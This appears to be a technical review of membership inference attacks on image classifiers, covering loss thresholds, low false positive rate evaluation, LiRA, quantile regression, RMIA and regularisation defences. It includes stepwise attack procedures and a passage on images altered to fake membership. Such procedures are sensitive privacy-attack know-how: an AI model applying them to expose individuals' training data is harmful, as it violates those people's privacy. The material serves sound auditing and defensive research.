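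Choosing the best threshold on the same images used for the test also makes an attack look better than it is. Even if the scores are random, some threshold will separate members from non-members slightly by chance. The best threshold on random scores has an average balanced accuracy of about 50.4% with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, which is harmless, but about 54% with 100 of each. The effect matters most when each class has its own threshold, because a class may have only a hundred images or so.

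Descriptions of the attack often leave the threshold unclear. The survey by Hu and colleagues says in words that the attack compares an image's loss with the average loss of all training members, but its formula gives only an unspecified "preset threshold". To reproduce a result, a reader needs to know whether the researchers used the average training loss or another threshold, its numerical value, and which images and models they used to set it. If they used a shadow model, they should also say whether its training matched the target's, including any defence, and whether the images used to set the threshold were separate from those used to test it.

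Papers should also give the TPR and FPR at the chosen threshold, from which readers can calculate the precision for any prior. Papers that report precision or accuracy should state the share of members among the images used to test the attack, and any "advantage" should be defined, since researchers use the word in different ways. For results that do not depend on one threshold, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which makes the low-FPR region visible, and giving the TPR at a fixed low FPR such as 0.1%. The number of non-members also matters, because with 1,000 of them an FPR of 0.1% is a single false positive.

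## 2021: the attack fails when false accusations must be rare

The thresholds that give the best balanced accuracy often flag a large share of non-members as members. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attack still works when the attacker can tolerate only a few false accusations. On CIFAR-10, the loss threshold was no better than guessing at any false positive rate (FPR) below 20%.

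### The lowest and the highest losses

Carlini and colleagues tested the loss-threshold attack on the CIFAR-10 network described at the beginning, a ResNet that was trained on 25,000 images and classified 92% of new ones correctly. The attack had a balanced accuracy of about 60%, which looks like a privacy problem. They then checked the images on which the attack should be most reliable.

Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, about 500 of the 50,000 members and non-members, only 48% were members. "Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" calls this worse than random guessing. But with 500 images, chance alone moves the result by about 2 percentage points in either direction, so 48% is not clearly different from the 50% expected from guessing.

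For the 1% of images with the highest loss, the answer "non-member" was right every time. The gap attack would have identified these images too. The network classified all its training images correctly, so any image it got wrong had to be a non-member, and it got about 2,000 wrong, more than enough to fill the top 1%.

Carlini and colleagues conclude that the loss threshold is good at recognising non-members but practically useless for recognising members. An attack that was good at recognising members but practically useless for recognising non-members would have the same balanced accuracy but threaten privacy much more.

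The ROC curve shows the same failure. A false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% allows 25 false accusations among 25,000 non-members, and random guessing at that rate would also find about 25 members. At this FPR, the loss threshold's true positive rate (TPR) rounded to 0.0%, which means it found fewer than 13 members. The TPR was also 0.0% on a CIFAR-100 network where the attack's balanced accuracy was 78%.

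Rounding error may explain why the attack did worse than chance. If *p* is the probability the model gives the true class, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ranks the images exactly as the loss does, but a computer can calculate it more precisely when *p* is very close to 1. When Carlini and colleagues used this quantity instead of the loss, the TPR rose only to 0.1%, which is what guessing would achieve, so the extra precision did not make the lowest losses informative.

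### Why the lowest losses do not single out members

An image's loss depends on how difficult the image is and whether the model was trained on it. To separate the two effects, Carlini and colleagues repeated an experiment by Feldman and Zhang. They trained 1,024 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and recorded the loss on each image under every network. For four of the images, they drew separate histograms of the losses from networks that were trained on the image and networks that weren't.

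They chose the four images to show that difficulty has two sides:

| | Low loss when left out of training | High loss when left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| **Very low loss when trained on** | A typical image that is easy to fit | An unusual image that is easy to fit |
| **Higher loss when trained on** | A typical image that is hard to fit | An unusual image that is hard to fit |

A typical, easy image usually has a very low loss whether or not the network was trained on it, so the low loss is hardly any evidence of membership. For an unusual image that is easy to fit, the same loss is strong evidence, because networks not trained on the image have a high loss on it. The loss-threshold attack classifies both images the same way. Its only reliable conclusion is that an image with a high loss is a non-member.

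An invented example with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members shows how this produces a respectable balanced accuracy:

| Loss | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 (very easy images) | 200 | 200 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 800 | 600 |
| Above 0.1 | 0 | 200 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the attack catches all the members and flags 800 non-members, so its balanced accuracy is 60%. All of its advantage comes from the 200 non-members with a high loss. If the attacker lowers the threshold to 0.001 to avoid false accusations, the attack flags 200 members and 200 non-members. If members and non-members among these very easy images have similar losses, lowering the threshold further doesn't help, and the attack is no better than chance at any FPR up to 20%, as on the real network.

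In the earlier example with eight images, a non-member had the lowest loss, so every threshold that caught a member also flagged that non-member. Sablayrolles and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that a low loss is ambiguous. The work in 2021 showed how completely this ambiguity makes the attack fail when false accusations must be rare.

### False positives in other experiments

Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found high false positive rates in attacks that feed the class probabilities to a trained classifier. They gave the attacker a large advantage by revealing the membership of up to 80% of the images and testing on the rest. The results for three publicly available CIFAR-100 networks were:

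| Network | Accuracy on new images | Attack's precision | Attack's balanced accuracy | Attack's FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.9% | 91.9% | 74.0% | 38.9% |
| ResNet | 74.1% | 87.3% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| DenseNet | 82.8% | 87.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% |

The precisions look good only because there were five members for every non-member, the ratio of training to test images in CIFAR. Always answering "member" would give a precision of 83.3%. On the ResNet, the same attack's precision fell to 57.7% with equal numbers of members and non-members, and to 21.4% with five non-members per member.

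Rezaei and Liu also tested the attack on only the images that the networks classified correctly. On these, a CIFAR-10 ResNet had an average confidence of 99.1% for members and 98.0% for non-members. The attack's accuracy was 51.8%, close to chance, and it wrongly flagged 92% of the non-members as members. Its highest accuracy on such images was 60.6%, for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, where it still flagged 77% of the non-members. This fits the explanation that a network's output for easy images is much the same whether or not it was trained on them.

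They did not test a plain loss threshold or measure success at very low false positive rates (FPRs). They said they could reduce false positives by changing the cut-off, but they found no attack with both high accuracy and a low FPR. They also warned that unusual images might be more vulnerable. LiRA later identified 8.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1% on the CIFAR-10 network where the loss threshold had identified practically none.

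*To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2021) attributes the false positives to overconfidence. Neural networks often assign a probability close to 1 to images they have never seen, including some they misclassify. The experiments used three attacks from *ML-Leaks*, based respectively on the highest probability, the entropy and the three highest probabilities. Against three CIFAR-10 networks, these attacks identified 80% to 100% of members but also flagged 45% to 60% of non-members as members.

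On a network that recognises dog breeds, the highest probability averaged about 0.998 for the non-members that the attacks flagged and 0.76 for those they did not. An attack that applies a threshold to the highest probability will inevitably produce some such difference. But the difference was just as large for the attack that trains a classifier on three probabilities, which suggests that this classifier also relied mainly on the highest one.

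Hintersdorf and colleagues then trained the same type of network with label smoothing, which trains it to give the right answer a probability slightly below 1. Its accuracy on new dog pictures rose from 59.7% to 64.7%. The FPR of the highest-probability attack fell from 39% to 24%, and the area under its ROC curve rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The network leaked more even though its accuracy gap was smaller, because its confidence differed more between members and non-members.

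None of these three attacks uses the true label, so they can flag an image that the model misclassifies with confidence. Their false positive rates may not apply to the loss threshold, which would not flag such an image. Both kinds of attack wrongly flag non-members that the model classifies confidently and correctly.

This problem would remain even without overconfidence. Suppose a network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.999 on each of many new images and is right about 999 in 1,000 of them. Its confidence is justified, but its low losses still do not distinguish these images from members. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that there may be no meaningful membership inference attack at all, but their experiments don't support so broad a claim because they did not test any attack that accounts for each image's difficulty.

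### Images altered to look like members

Because the attack treats a low loss as evidence of membership, someone who supplies the image can fake that evidence. In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered non-member images to raise the network's confidence in the true class, with changes too small for a person to notice. On CIFAR-10, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the loss threshold fell from 0.63 to 0.05, which means that an altered non-member had a lower loss than a member about 95% of the time.

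LiRA was much less affected, falling from 0.72 to 0.65. This may be because it compares an image's loss with the values typical when that image is a member, and an unnaturally low loss is not typical then either. But correcting for difficulty is not enough by itself to protect an attack from manipulation. Two other attacks also correct for difficulty, and while RMIA held up about as well as LiRA, the AUC of Attack R fell to 0.11.

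Gao and colleagues point out that someone could use altered images to claim falsely that a company had trained on their pictures. The method doesn't work against an auditor who already has the original image. They also found that the way the loss responds to small changes in an image distinguishes most altered images from real members. These results mean that even an extremely low loss is poor evidence of membership if the image comes from someone with an interest in the outcome.

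### The case for measuring success at a low false positive rate

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by their TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. One reason is that balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, but they are often not equally bad for an attacker. For example, some attackers try to extract training data from a model by generating many candidates and using membership inference to pick out the real ones. If they miss a member, they lose one example, but many false positives make the whole output useless. Researchers who study spam, malware and network intrusion also concentrate on low FPRs, for similar reasons.

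Another reason is that an average can conceal serious harm to a few people. Carlini and colleagues imagine two attacks:

- Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else.
- Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about everyone.

Attacks A and B have the same balanced accuracy, since 0.001 · 1 + 0.999 · 0.5 = 0.5005. In a population of a million, attack A reveals the membership status of 1,000 people with certainty. Attack B gets about 500 more answers right than random guessing would, but nobody can tell which ones.

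The proposed measure separates the two attacks more clearly at lower FPRs. Attack A finds 0.1% of members without any false positives, and can then guess at random until it reaches the permitted FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR is about 0.2%, twice that of attack B. At an FPR of 0.001%, its TPR is about 0.101%, roughly 100 times that of attack B.

Attack A has an AUC barely above the 0.5 of random guessing. Carlini and colleagues put it at about 0.51, but direct calculation gives a value closer to 0.501. Both figures are lower than the AUC of the loss-threshold attack, even though that attack cannot identify anyone with confidence. The AUC gives a lot of weight to thresholds that no careful attacker would use. For random guessing, three quarters of the area under the curve comes from false positive rates above 50%.

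Real attacks also show that average performance can differ from performance at low false positive rates. An attack by Long and colleagues, which makes confident guesses only about unusual images, had a balanced accuracy of 53.5% on CIFAR-10 but found 2.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. *ImpMIA* describes the opposite case, an attack called GradNorm whose AUC looked competitive because the non-members in that test had low confidence, but which failed at low false positive rates.

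The measure needs a large test set. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) recommends using it alongside the AUC, and only when there are enough examples for a reliable estimate. With 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.001% corresponds to a quarter of an image, so a single run can measure only how many members the attack finds before its first false positive. Carlini and colleagues repeated their CIFAR experiments ten times, but even 250,000 tests on non-members allow only two or three false positives at that rate.

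Even when the FPR is low, many accusations can be false. Jebreel and colleagues object that the FPR does not account for the membership prior. If one image in ten is a member, and an attack finds 1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, only 53% of its accusations are correct, far below the 95% precision that they require.

The FPR depends on which non-members the researchers test. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) examines non-members that resemble an image the attack has identified as a member. An FPR of 0.01% could become hundreds or thousands of times higher on these non-members. A company accused of training on an image could therefore find or create similar images it had not trained on, show that the attack flags them too, and discredit the evidence.

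### When an average is the right measure

Balanced accuracy is suitable when a missed member and a false accusation are about equally harmful, as Chen and colleagues note. It also suits research on average leakage. For example, Yeom's result linking the bounded-loss rule to the generalization gap concerns averages, so it could not be tested by measuring only the most exposed images. Someone who wants to know whether any patient is at risk needs a different measure.

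For some uses, missing a member is the worse error. Chen and colleagues give the examples of a copyright owner looking for every work that a model may have used, and a developer removing unauthorised images from a training set. People can check the flagged images afterwards, so false positives waste time but do little other harm. For these cases, they propose measuring the share of non-members that the attack correctly rules out while missing very few members, such as one in 1,000.

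The loss threshold is more useful for ruling out non-members than for identifying members, because only its "non-member" answers are reliable. On the CIFAR-10 network, an attacker could rule out every misclassified image, about 8% of the non-members, without wrongly excluding any members. Random guessing that wrongly excluded one member in 1,000 would rule out only 0.1% of non-members. But the attacker would still have to check the other 92% of non-members, so this saves only a modest amount of work.

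A small average advantage can also be useful when the question is about many images at once. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* suggests that current attacks may be better suited to groups of records, such as all those from one user, than to single records. Suppose a photographer wants to know whether a developer trained on all 1,000 of her pictures or on none. An attack that flags 90% of members and 70% of non-members has a balanced accuracy of 60% and cannot prove whether any one picture was used. Over the whole collection, it should flag about 900 pictures if the developer used them and about 700 if not. If the results for different pictures are independent, chance would change these counts by only about 10 to 15.

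The comparison works only if her pictures are about as hard to classify as the images used to estimate the two rates. If they are unusually easy, the attack could flag 900 of them even though the developer trained on none of them.

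## 2021 to 2026: attacks that give each image its own threshold

A loss of 0.05 is ordinary for an easy image and unusually low for a hard one, but an attack with a global threshold classifies both the same way. In 2019, Sablayrolles and colleagues derived a separate threshold for each image, τ(z), which is the typical loss on that image among models trained without it. Their attack based on this idea, MAST, improved accuracy by only half a percentage point. From late 2021, several groups returned to the idea with attacks that modify the loss-threshold attack, usually by changing where the threshold comes from.

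### Subtracting the average loss of other models

The simplest change is a subtraction. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, train one or more reference models on other images from the same source. A reference model is a shadow model that the attacker uses only for comparison. The attacker then computes

calibrated score = reference models' average loss on the image − target's loss on the image

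and answers "member" if the score exceeds a constant. Each image thus has its own loss threshold, which is the reference models' average minus that constant. Suppose the target has a loss of 0.05 on two images, and the reference models average 0.06 on the first and 1.80 on the second. The scores are 0.01 and 1.75, so only the second image looks like a member.

In most of their experiments, Watson and colleagues used a single reference model. The most accurate constant was often barely above zero, so an attacker who cannot tune it can simply check whether the target does better on the image than the reference model. The results for the loss were mixed:

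| Target | AUC, loss threshold | AUC, calibrated | Accuracy, loss threshold | Accuracy, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 71.2% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.603 | 0.690 | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.903 | 91.1% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100, augmented | 0.812 | 0.844 | 78.5% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.547 | 0.557 | 54.2% | 54.5% |

Calibration lowered attack accuracy by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.2 points on CIFAR-100 when the developers had not used augmentation. The paper describes calibrated attacks as at least as accurate as uncalibrated ones in almost all settings, which is too generous for these results.

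Subtraction discards the loss itself. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) points out that this greatly raises the scores of some non-members with medium or large losses. A hard non-member with a loss of 2.0 on the target and 3.0 on the reference model scores 1.0, even though a loss of 2.0 would be very unusual for a member. An easy member with losses of 0.01 and 0.05 scores only 0.04. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) therefore gives an attack classifier both the original and the calibrated score, along with the image's label and information about similar images.

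Watson and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation, for attackers who have the target's weights. The attacker continues training a copy of the target on other images instead of training a reference model from scratch. This tends to raise the loss first on the target's most unusual training images, so those images get a high calibrated score. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, this version gave an AUC of 0.708, about halfway between the plain loss threshold and the full method.

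### From one threshold to a threshold for each image and model

Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, put the global threshold and its alternatives into one scheme. The attacker always chooses an acceptable FPR, α, collects losses from cases where the example is not a member, and sets the threshold so that a share α of those losses fall below it. The attacks differ in which losses the attacker collects:

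| Attack | Losses the attacker collects | Threshold varies by | TPR at an FPR of about 5% | TPR at an FPR of about 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Shadow models' losses on other examples of the same class | Class | 6.6% | 57.6% |
| P | The target's losses on other examples | Target model | 6.6% | 59.2% |
| R | Reference models' losses on the example itself | Example | 20.4% | 73.0% |
| D | Losses on the example itself of models that imitate the target | Example and target model | 18.0% | 78.0% |
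| L | Losses on the example itself of models trained on all the other members | Example and target model | 81.6% | 96.8% |

The rates come from 500 members and 500 non-members in the shopping records. Attack P is the loss-threshold attack with a threshold set from known non-members, and Attack S sets a separate threshold for each class. The two attacks classified 89% of the members the same way at the higher FPR, although S used 999 shadow models and P used none. Training that many models therefore adds little if the attacker only uses them to set a threshold for a whole class.

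Attack R instead sets each image's threshold from the reference models' losses on that image. With 1,000 reference models and an α of 1%, the threshold is roughly the tenth-lowest of those losses. This tripled the TPR at an FPR of 5%.

In Attack D, the attacker uses the target model to label fresh examples with class probabilities, then trains new models on them, a technique called distillation. The new models should behave as the target would if it had not been trained on the example under test. At low FPRs, Attack D did slightly worse than Attack R, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the new models imitating the target imperfectly. Attack D approximates an ideal, Attack L, in which the attacker already knows every other training example. That is unrealistic for an outsider but possible for an auditor. Attack L found four times as many members as Attack R at the lower FPR, so the realistic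 attacks miss much of what the model leaks.

The ranking by AUC was the same on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. But Attack R has a practical limit at low FPRs, because with N reference models, the lowest loss among them corresponds to an FPR of about 1/N. An attacker who wants an FPR of 0.1% needs about 1,000 models or some way to extrapolate.

### LiRA

Carlini and colleagues extrapolate by assuming that an image's scores follow a normal distribution across models. A mean and a variance then determine how rare an extreme score is, and a few dozen models are enough to estimate both. The loss itself isn't suitable, because it piles up near zero. LiRA instead applies the logit function to *p*, the probability that a model gives to the true class:

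φ = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

φ is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for 0.99 and 9.2 for 0.9999. It is roughly normally distributed across shadow models. The attack then works as follows.

1. The attacker trains shadow models on random halves of a pool that contains the image under test. About half of these are "in" models, trained on the image, and the rest are "out" models.
2. The attacker computes φ for the image on every shadow model.
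3. The attacker calculates the mean and variance of φ separately for the "in" and "out" models, which gives two normal curves.
4. The attacker sends the image to the target and computes φ from its answer.
5. The attacker divides the height of the "in" curve at this φ by the height of the "out" curve. The result is the likelihood ratio Λ.
6. The attacker answers "member" if Λ exceeds a threshold.

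This threshold on Λ is the same for all images, but it corresponds to a different loss for each image. LiRA uses a ratio because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that, at any fixed FPR, the test with the highest TPR is a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The lemma applies to the distribution of whole models, which nobody can calculate, so LiRA uses the distribution of one number per model instead.

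An invented example shows the effect on two images to which the target gives the same probability:

| | Easy image | Unusual image |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability for the true class | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| φ | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| "In" models: mean and standard deviation of φ | 5.0 and 1.0 | 4.5 and 1.0 |
| "Out" models: mean and standard deviation of φ | 4.5 and 1.0 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Likelihood ratio Λ | 0.93 | 62 |
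| Chance that an "out" model has so high a φ | 46% | 0.3% |

The loss threshold cannot separate these images, since both have a loss of 0.01. Under LiRA, the easy image's loss is no real evidence either way, but the unusual image is 62 times as likely to have a loss of 0.01 if it is a member as it is if it is not. Its probability of membership is therefore 98% if half of the candidate images are members, but 39% if only one in a hundred is.

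The full attack requires new shadow models whenever the attacker wants to test an image that was not in the original pool. In the offline variant, the attacker trains only "out" models, before knowing which images to test, and scores an image by

Λ = 1 − Pr(Z > φ)

where Z is normal with the mean and variance of the "out" models. The two images above score 0.54 and 0.997. This is Attack R with a normal curve in place of a count.

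The attack uses the same set of shadow models for every image in the pool. A CIFAR model takes about six minutes to train, so training 256 one after another takes about 26 hours. With fewer than 64 models, the variance estimates become unreliable, so it is better to estimate one variance for all images and a separate mean for each.

The attacker can also query the target with mirrored and shifted copies of the image, because developers often train on such copies. Carlini and colleagues added these changes to the loss threshold one after another and measured the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10:

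| Attack so far | One threshold for all images | Thresholds from "out" models | Thresholds from "in" and "out" models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| With φ in place of the loss | 0.1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| With normal curves | – | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| With extra queries | 0.1% | 7.1% | 8.4% |

The top row holds the plain loss threshold, the calibrated score and MAST, and the bottom row ends with offline and full LiRA. The other refinements raise the TPR about fivefold when each image has its own threshold, but have almost no effect on it when the threshold is global.

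### Two measures, two rankings

Carlini and colleagues also ran the earlier attacks on the same CIFAR targets, giving 256 shadow models to those that use them:

| Attack | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri's attack | 59.6% | 74.5% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
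| Long's attack on unusual images | 53.5% | 54.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| MAST | 56.3% | 69.1% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| Calibrated score | 59.1% | 70.1% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 82.6% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the loss threshold ranks second by balanced accuracy and last by TPR. MAST is 9 points less accurate than the loss threshold, but it identifies 7.4% of members at an FPR where the loss threshold identifies almost none. Choosing an attack by accuracy would therefore rule out methods that can identify individual members.

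The reversal occurs because the two attacks are good at identifying different non-members. A global threshold is accurate because it correctly rejects non-members with a high loss, whose scores calibration can wrongly raise. Calibration removes easy non-members from the top of the ranking, which matters most at low FPRs. LiRA probably does well on both measures because it also models members. If an image's loss is higher than any "in" model would give it, Λ is very small and LiRA classifies the image as a non-member.

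LiRA still leads at an FPR of 0.001%, where it identifies 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100. The shadow models' training sets overlapped with the target's, but using disjoint sets made no difference in a separate test on a larger dataset.

### Predicting the threshold from the image

Training shadow models for a large network takes a lot of compute, and the attacker must know roughly how the developers trained the target. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs neither shadow models nor that knowledge. The attacker instead trains one model that predicts an image's threshold from the image itself.

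They start from another way to define the global threshold. Let *s* be the target's confidence score for a non-member and *q* the threshold. The pinball loss is

max{α·(*q* − *s*), (1 − α)·(*s* − *q*)}

With α = 0.01, the penalty is 0.99 for a threshold one unit below the score and 0.01 for a threshold one unit above it. The constant *q* with the lowest average penalty is the one that only 1% of non-members' scores exceed, which is the global threshold for an FPR of 1%. The attack replaces this constant with a function of the image.

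1. The attacker collects labelled images that are not in the training set and queries the target on each.
2. For each image, the attacker records *s*, the raw score of the true class minus the highest raw score of any other class.
3. The attacker trains a network to predict *q* from the image by minimising the pinball loss.
4. The attacker flags a new image if its *s* is at least the predicted *q*.

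In theory, if the network minimises the average pinball loss over all non-members, the FPR is exactly α. This holds on average, not for every image. In practice, the network has to learn what makes an image easy for the target, and this takes a lot of data. The results on ResNet-50 targets, converted from the published precisions to the TPR at an FPR of 1%, were:

| Dataset | Global threshold | LiRA, 8 shadow models | Quantile regression |
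|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.4% | 24% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.9% | 17% | 38% |

On the CIFAR datasets, where the attacker had 25,000 non-members to learn from, quantile regression was only modestly better than a global threshold. On ImageNet, where the attacker had about half a million non-members, it beat LiRA. Bertran and colleagues ran LiRA there with at most 8 shadow models, and for 64 shadow models they used Carlini and colleagues' published curve.

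Quantile regression is also useful when the attacker has no images from the class in question. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) considers auditors who check whether a developer trained on images of child sexual abuse, which the auditors may not legally collect. A shadow model trained without any images from a class gives that class a probability near zero, so almost any confidence from the target model looks like evidence of membership, whether or not the image was in the training set.

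They left out one of CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes at a time and tested the attacks on that class. At an FPR of 1%, LiRA found 1.4% of members on average, close to the result for a global threshold, and quantile regression found 3.8%. The results for single classes are rough because, with 500 non-members per class, an FPR of 1% corresponds to five false positives. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, quantile regression's advantage was small.

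On ImageNet, when the attacker had images from only 100 of the 1,000 classes, quantile regression also found about 3.8% of members from the other 900. With data from every class, it found 9.0%, far below the 38% calculated from the earlier paper. Thaker and colleagues used a score that ignores the true label, which may explain part of the difference.

### Comparing the image with other images

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, combine reference models with a comparison against other images. Their attack, RMIA, first computes ratio(x), which is the BASE ratio for image x: the target's probability for its true class divided by the reference models' average. It does the same for many other images z from the source. The score of x is the share of these images for which

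ratio(x) / ratio(z) ≥ γ

where γ is a constant of at least 1. Suppose x has a ratio of 1.58. If γ is 1 and 980 of 1,000 other images have a ratio of 1.58 or less, x scores 0.98. An attacker who flags scores of 0.99 or more, for an expected FPR of 1%, would not flag it. In the offline version, the reference models have not trained on x, so the attacker adjusts their average upwards to allow for the effect of training on it.

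With one or two reference models, RMIA found two to four times as many members at low FPRs as earlier attacks. LiRA needs more models than that to estimate a variance. RMIA's better ranking must come from the ratio itself, although Zarifzadeh and colleagues attribute the attack's strength partly to the comparison with other images. For a given target, the share of images that x beats never falls as ratio(x) rises, so in this basic form the comparison cannot change the order in which the attack ranks images, except by creating ties. It does put the score on a scale that lets the attacker choose a cut-off for a given FPR. This explanation agrees with the result that BASE and one version of RMIA rank images identically.

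### LiRA against better-trained models

Most tests of these attacks used targets with very high confidence on their training images, thresholds fitted to the target, and equal numbers of members and non-members. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) changed all three conditions in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They chose LiRA because they consider it the strongest black-box attack when the attacker has more than 128 shadow models. They cite a comparison in which LiRA found substantially more members than RMIA at an FPR of 0.1%, although Zarifzadeh and colleagues had reported that RMIA performs better at any budget.

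The first set of targets repeats the training of Carlini and colleagues. The second adds stronger regularisation, with more varied augmentation, dropout and a heavier penalty on large weights. The third also starts from a network that someone else has already trained on ImageNet. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues trained 256 models per setting and used each in turn as the target. With the best threshold for each target, the results on images were:

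| Target | Test accuracy | Test loss / training loss | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Loss threshold, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Loss threshold, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% | 0.10% | 0.600 |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 94.1% | 1.88 | 2.7% | 0.11% | 0.562 |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 97.0% | 1.36 | 0.5% | 0.11% | 0.531 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 69.3% | 10.16 | 15.8% | 0.10% | 0.699 |
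| CIFAR-100, regularised | 68.2% | 1.50 | 3.1% | 0.16% | 0.588 |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained | 83.6% | 1.84 | 2.4% | 0.16% | 0.585 |
| Traffic signs, original | 98.7% | 1.37 | 0.3% | 0.10% | 0.511 |
| Traffic signs, pre-trained | 98.9% | 1.01 | 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.516 |

Regularisation cut LiRA's TPR to between a fifth and a quarter of its former value with almost no loss of accuracy, and pre-training improved accuracy while lowering the TPR further. These figures somewhat overstate the protection, because they come from the version of LiRA that estimates a separate variance for each image. On the pre-trained CIFAR-10 targets, that version found 0.5% of members, while the version with one shared variance found 0.8%. Only the CIFAR or traffic-sign images counted as potential members, so the tests do not measure what a pre-trained network reveals about the ImageNet images used to pre-train it.

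Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues then took away the attacker's knowledge of the best threshold. For each target, they used the median of the thresholds that were right for the other 255 models. The intended FPR was 0.001%, and on CIFAR-10 LiRA achieved the following:

| Target | Achieved FPR | Achieved TPR | Precision, prior of 50% | Precision, prior of 10% | Precision, prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
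| Original | 0.002% | 3.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Regularised | 0.033% | 0.22% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Pre-trained | 0.017% | 0.08% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

On the regularised targets, the average FPR was 33 times the intended one, with a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points. Figures like these would result if one target in 256 had an FPR of about 7% and the rest were close to the intended rate. The precisions are averages over targets, so a single failure barely affects them. If all the accusations are pooled instead, the average rates imply a precision of only about 43% at a prior of 10%. An attacker who faces one model cannot tell whether it is the exception. With a shared variance, the achieved FPR stayed at 0.002% for all three kinds of target, and precision at a prior of 10% was 96.7% on the regularised targets and 83.5% on the pre-trained ones.

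An intended FPR of 0.1% was easier to achieve, with actual rates of 0.10%, 0.19% and 0.11%, but it allows more false positives. At a prior of 10%, precision was 91.9% on the original targets, 72.8% on the regularised ones and 37.3% on the pre-trained ones. At a prior of 1%, precision fell to 51.2%, 21.6% and 5.2%.

The flagged images also changed when Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds but the same training images. At an intended FPR of 0.001%, two runs agreed on about half of the images that either flagged. All 12 runs agreed on only 367 (7.6%) of the 4,833 images that at least one flagged. At an intended FPR of 0.1%, all 12 agreed on 15.2%.

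LiRA's ranking of images by vulnerability was steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between runs. Of the 500 most vulnerable images in one run, about 330 were also in the top 500 in another, and most of the others fell just below the cut-off. A developer who wants to find the most exposed images should therefore set a generous cut-off or combine several runs. The instability does not make a released model safe, because the attacker only has to attack that one model.

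### The ratio of test loss to training loss

Across 41 training configurations, LiRA tended to find more members when the ratio of average test loss to average training loss was higher. The gap between training and test accuracy is a less reliable predictor. Carlini and colleagues had found CIFAR-10 networks with identical accuracy gaps on which LiRA's TPR differed by a factor of 100.

The two sets of CIFAR-10 targets trained from scratch show why. Their accuracy gaps are similar, at 6.3 and 4.7 percentage points. The original targets have an average loss of 0.0032 on training images and 0.227 on new ones, equivalent to true-class probabilities of 0.997 and 0.80. The regularised targets have losses of 0.135 and 0.254, equivalent to 0.87 and 0.78. Regularisation made the networks much less confident on their training images but hardly changed their confidence on new ones. For a typical image,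 this moves the "in" curve towards the "out" curve, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1.

The results of Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues contain exceptions to the relationship they call clear and monotonic. The original CIFAR-10 targets have a ratio seven times that of the original CIFAR-100 targets, yet LiRA finds fewer members on them. On CIFAR-100, the pre-trained targets have a higher ratio than the regularised ones but leak slightly less. The ratio is a useful warning sign, especially for comparing versions of the same model, but it cannot replace an attack. A very low ratio can also mean that the model has not learned much, so developers should also check the test loss and accuracy.

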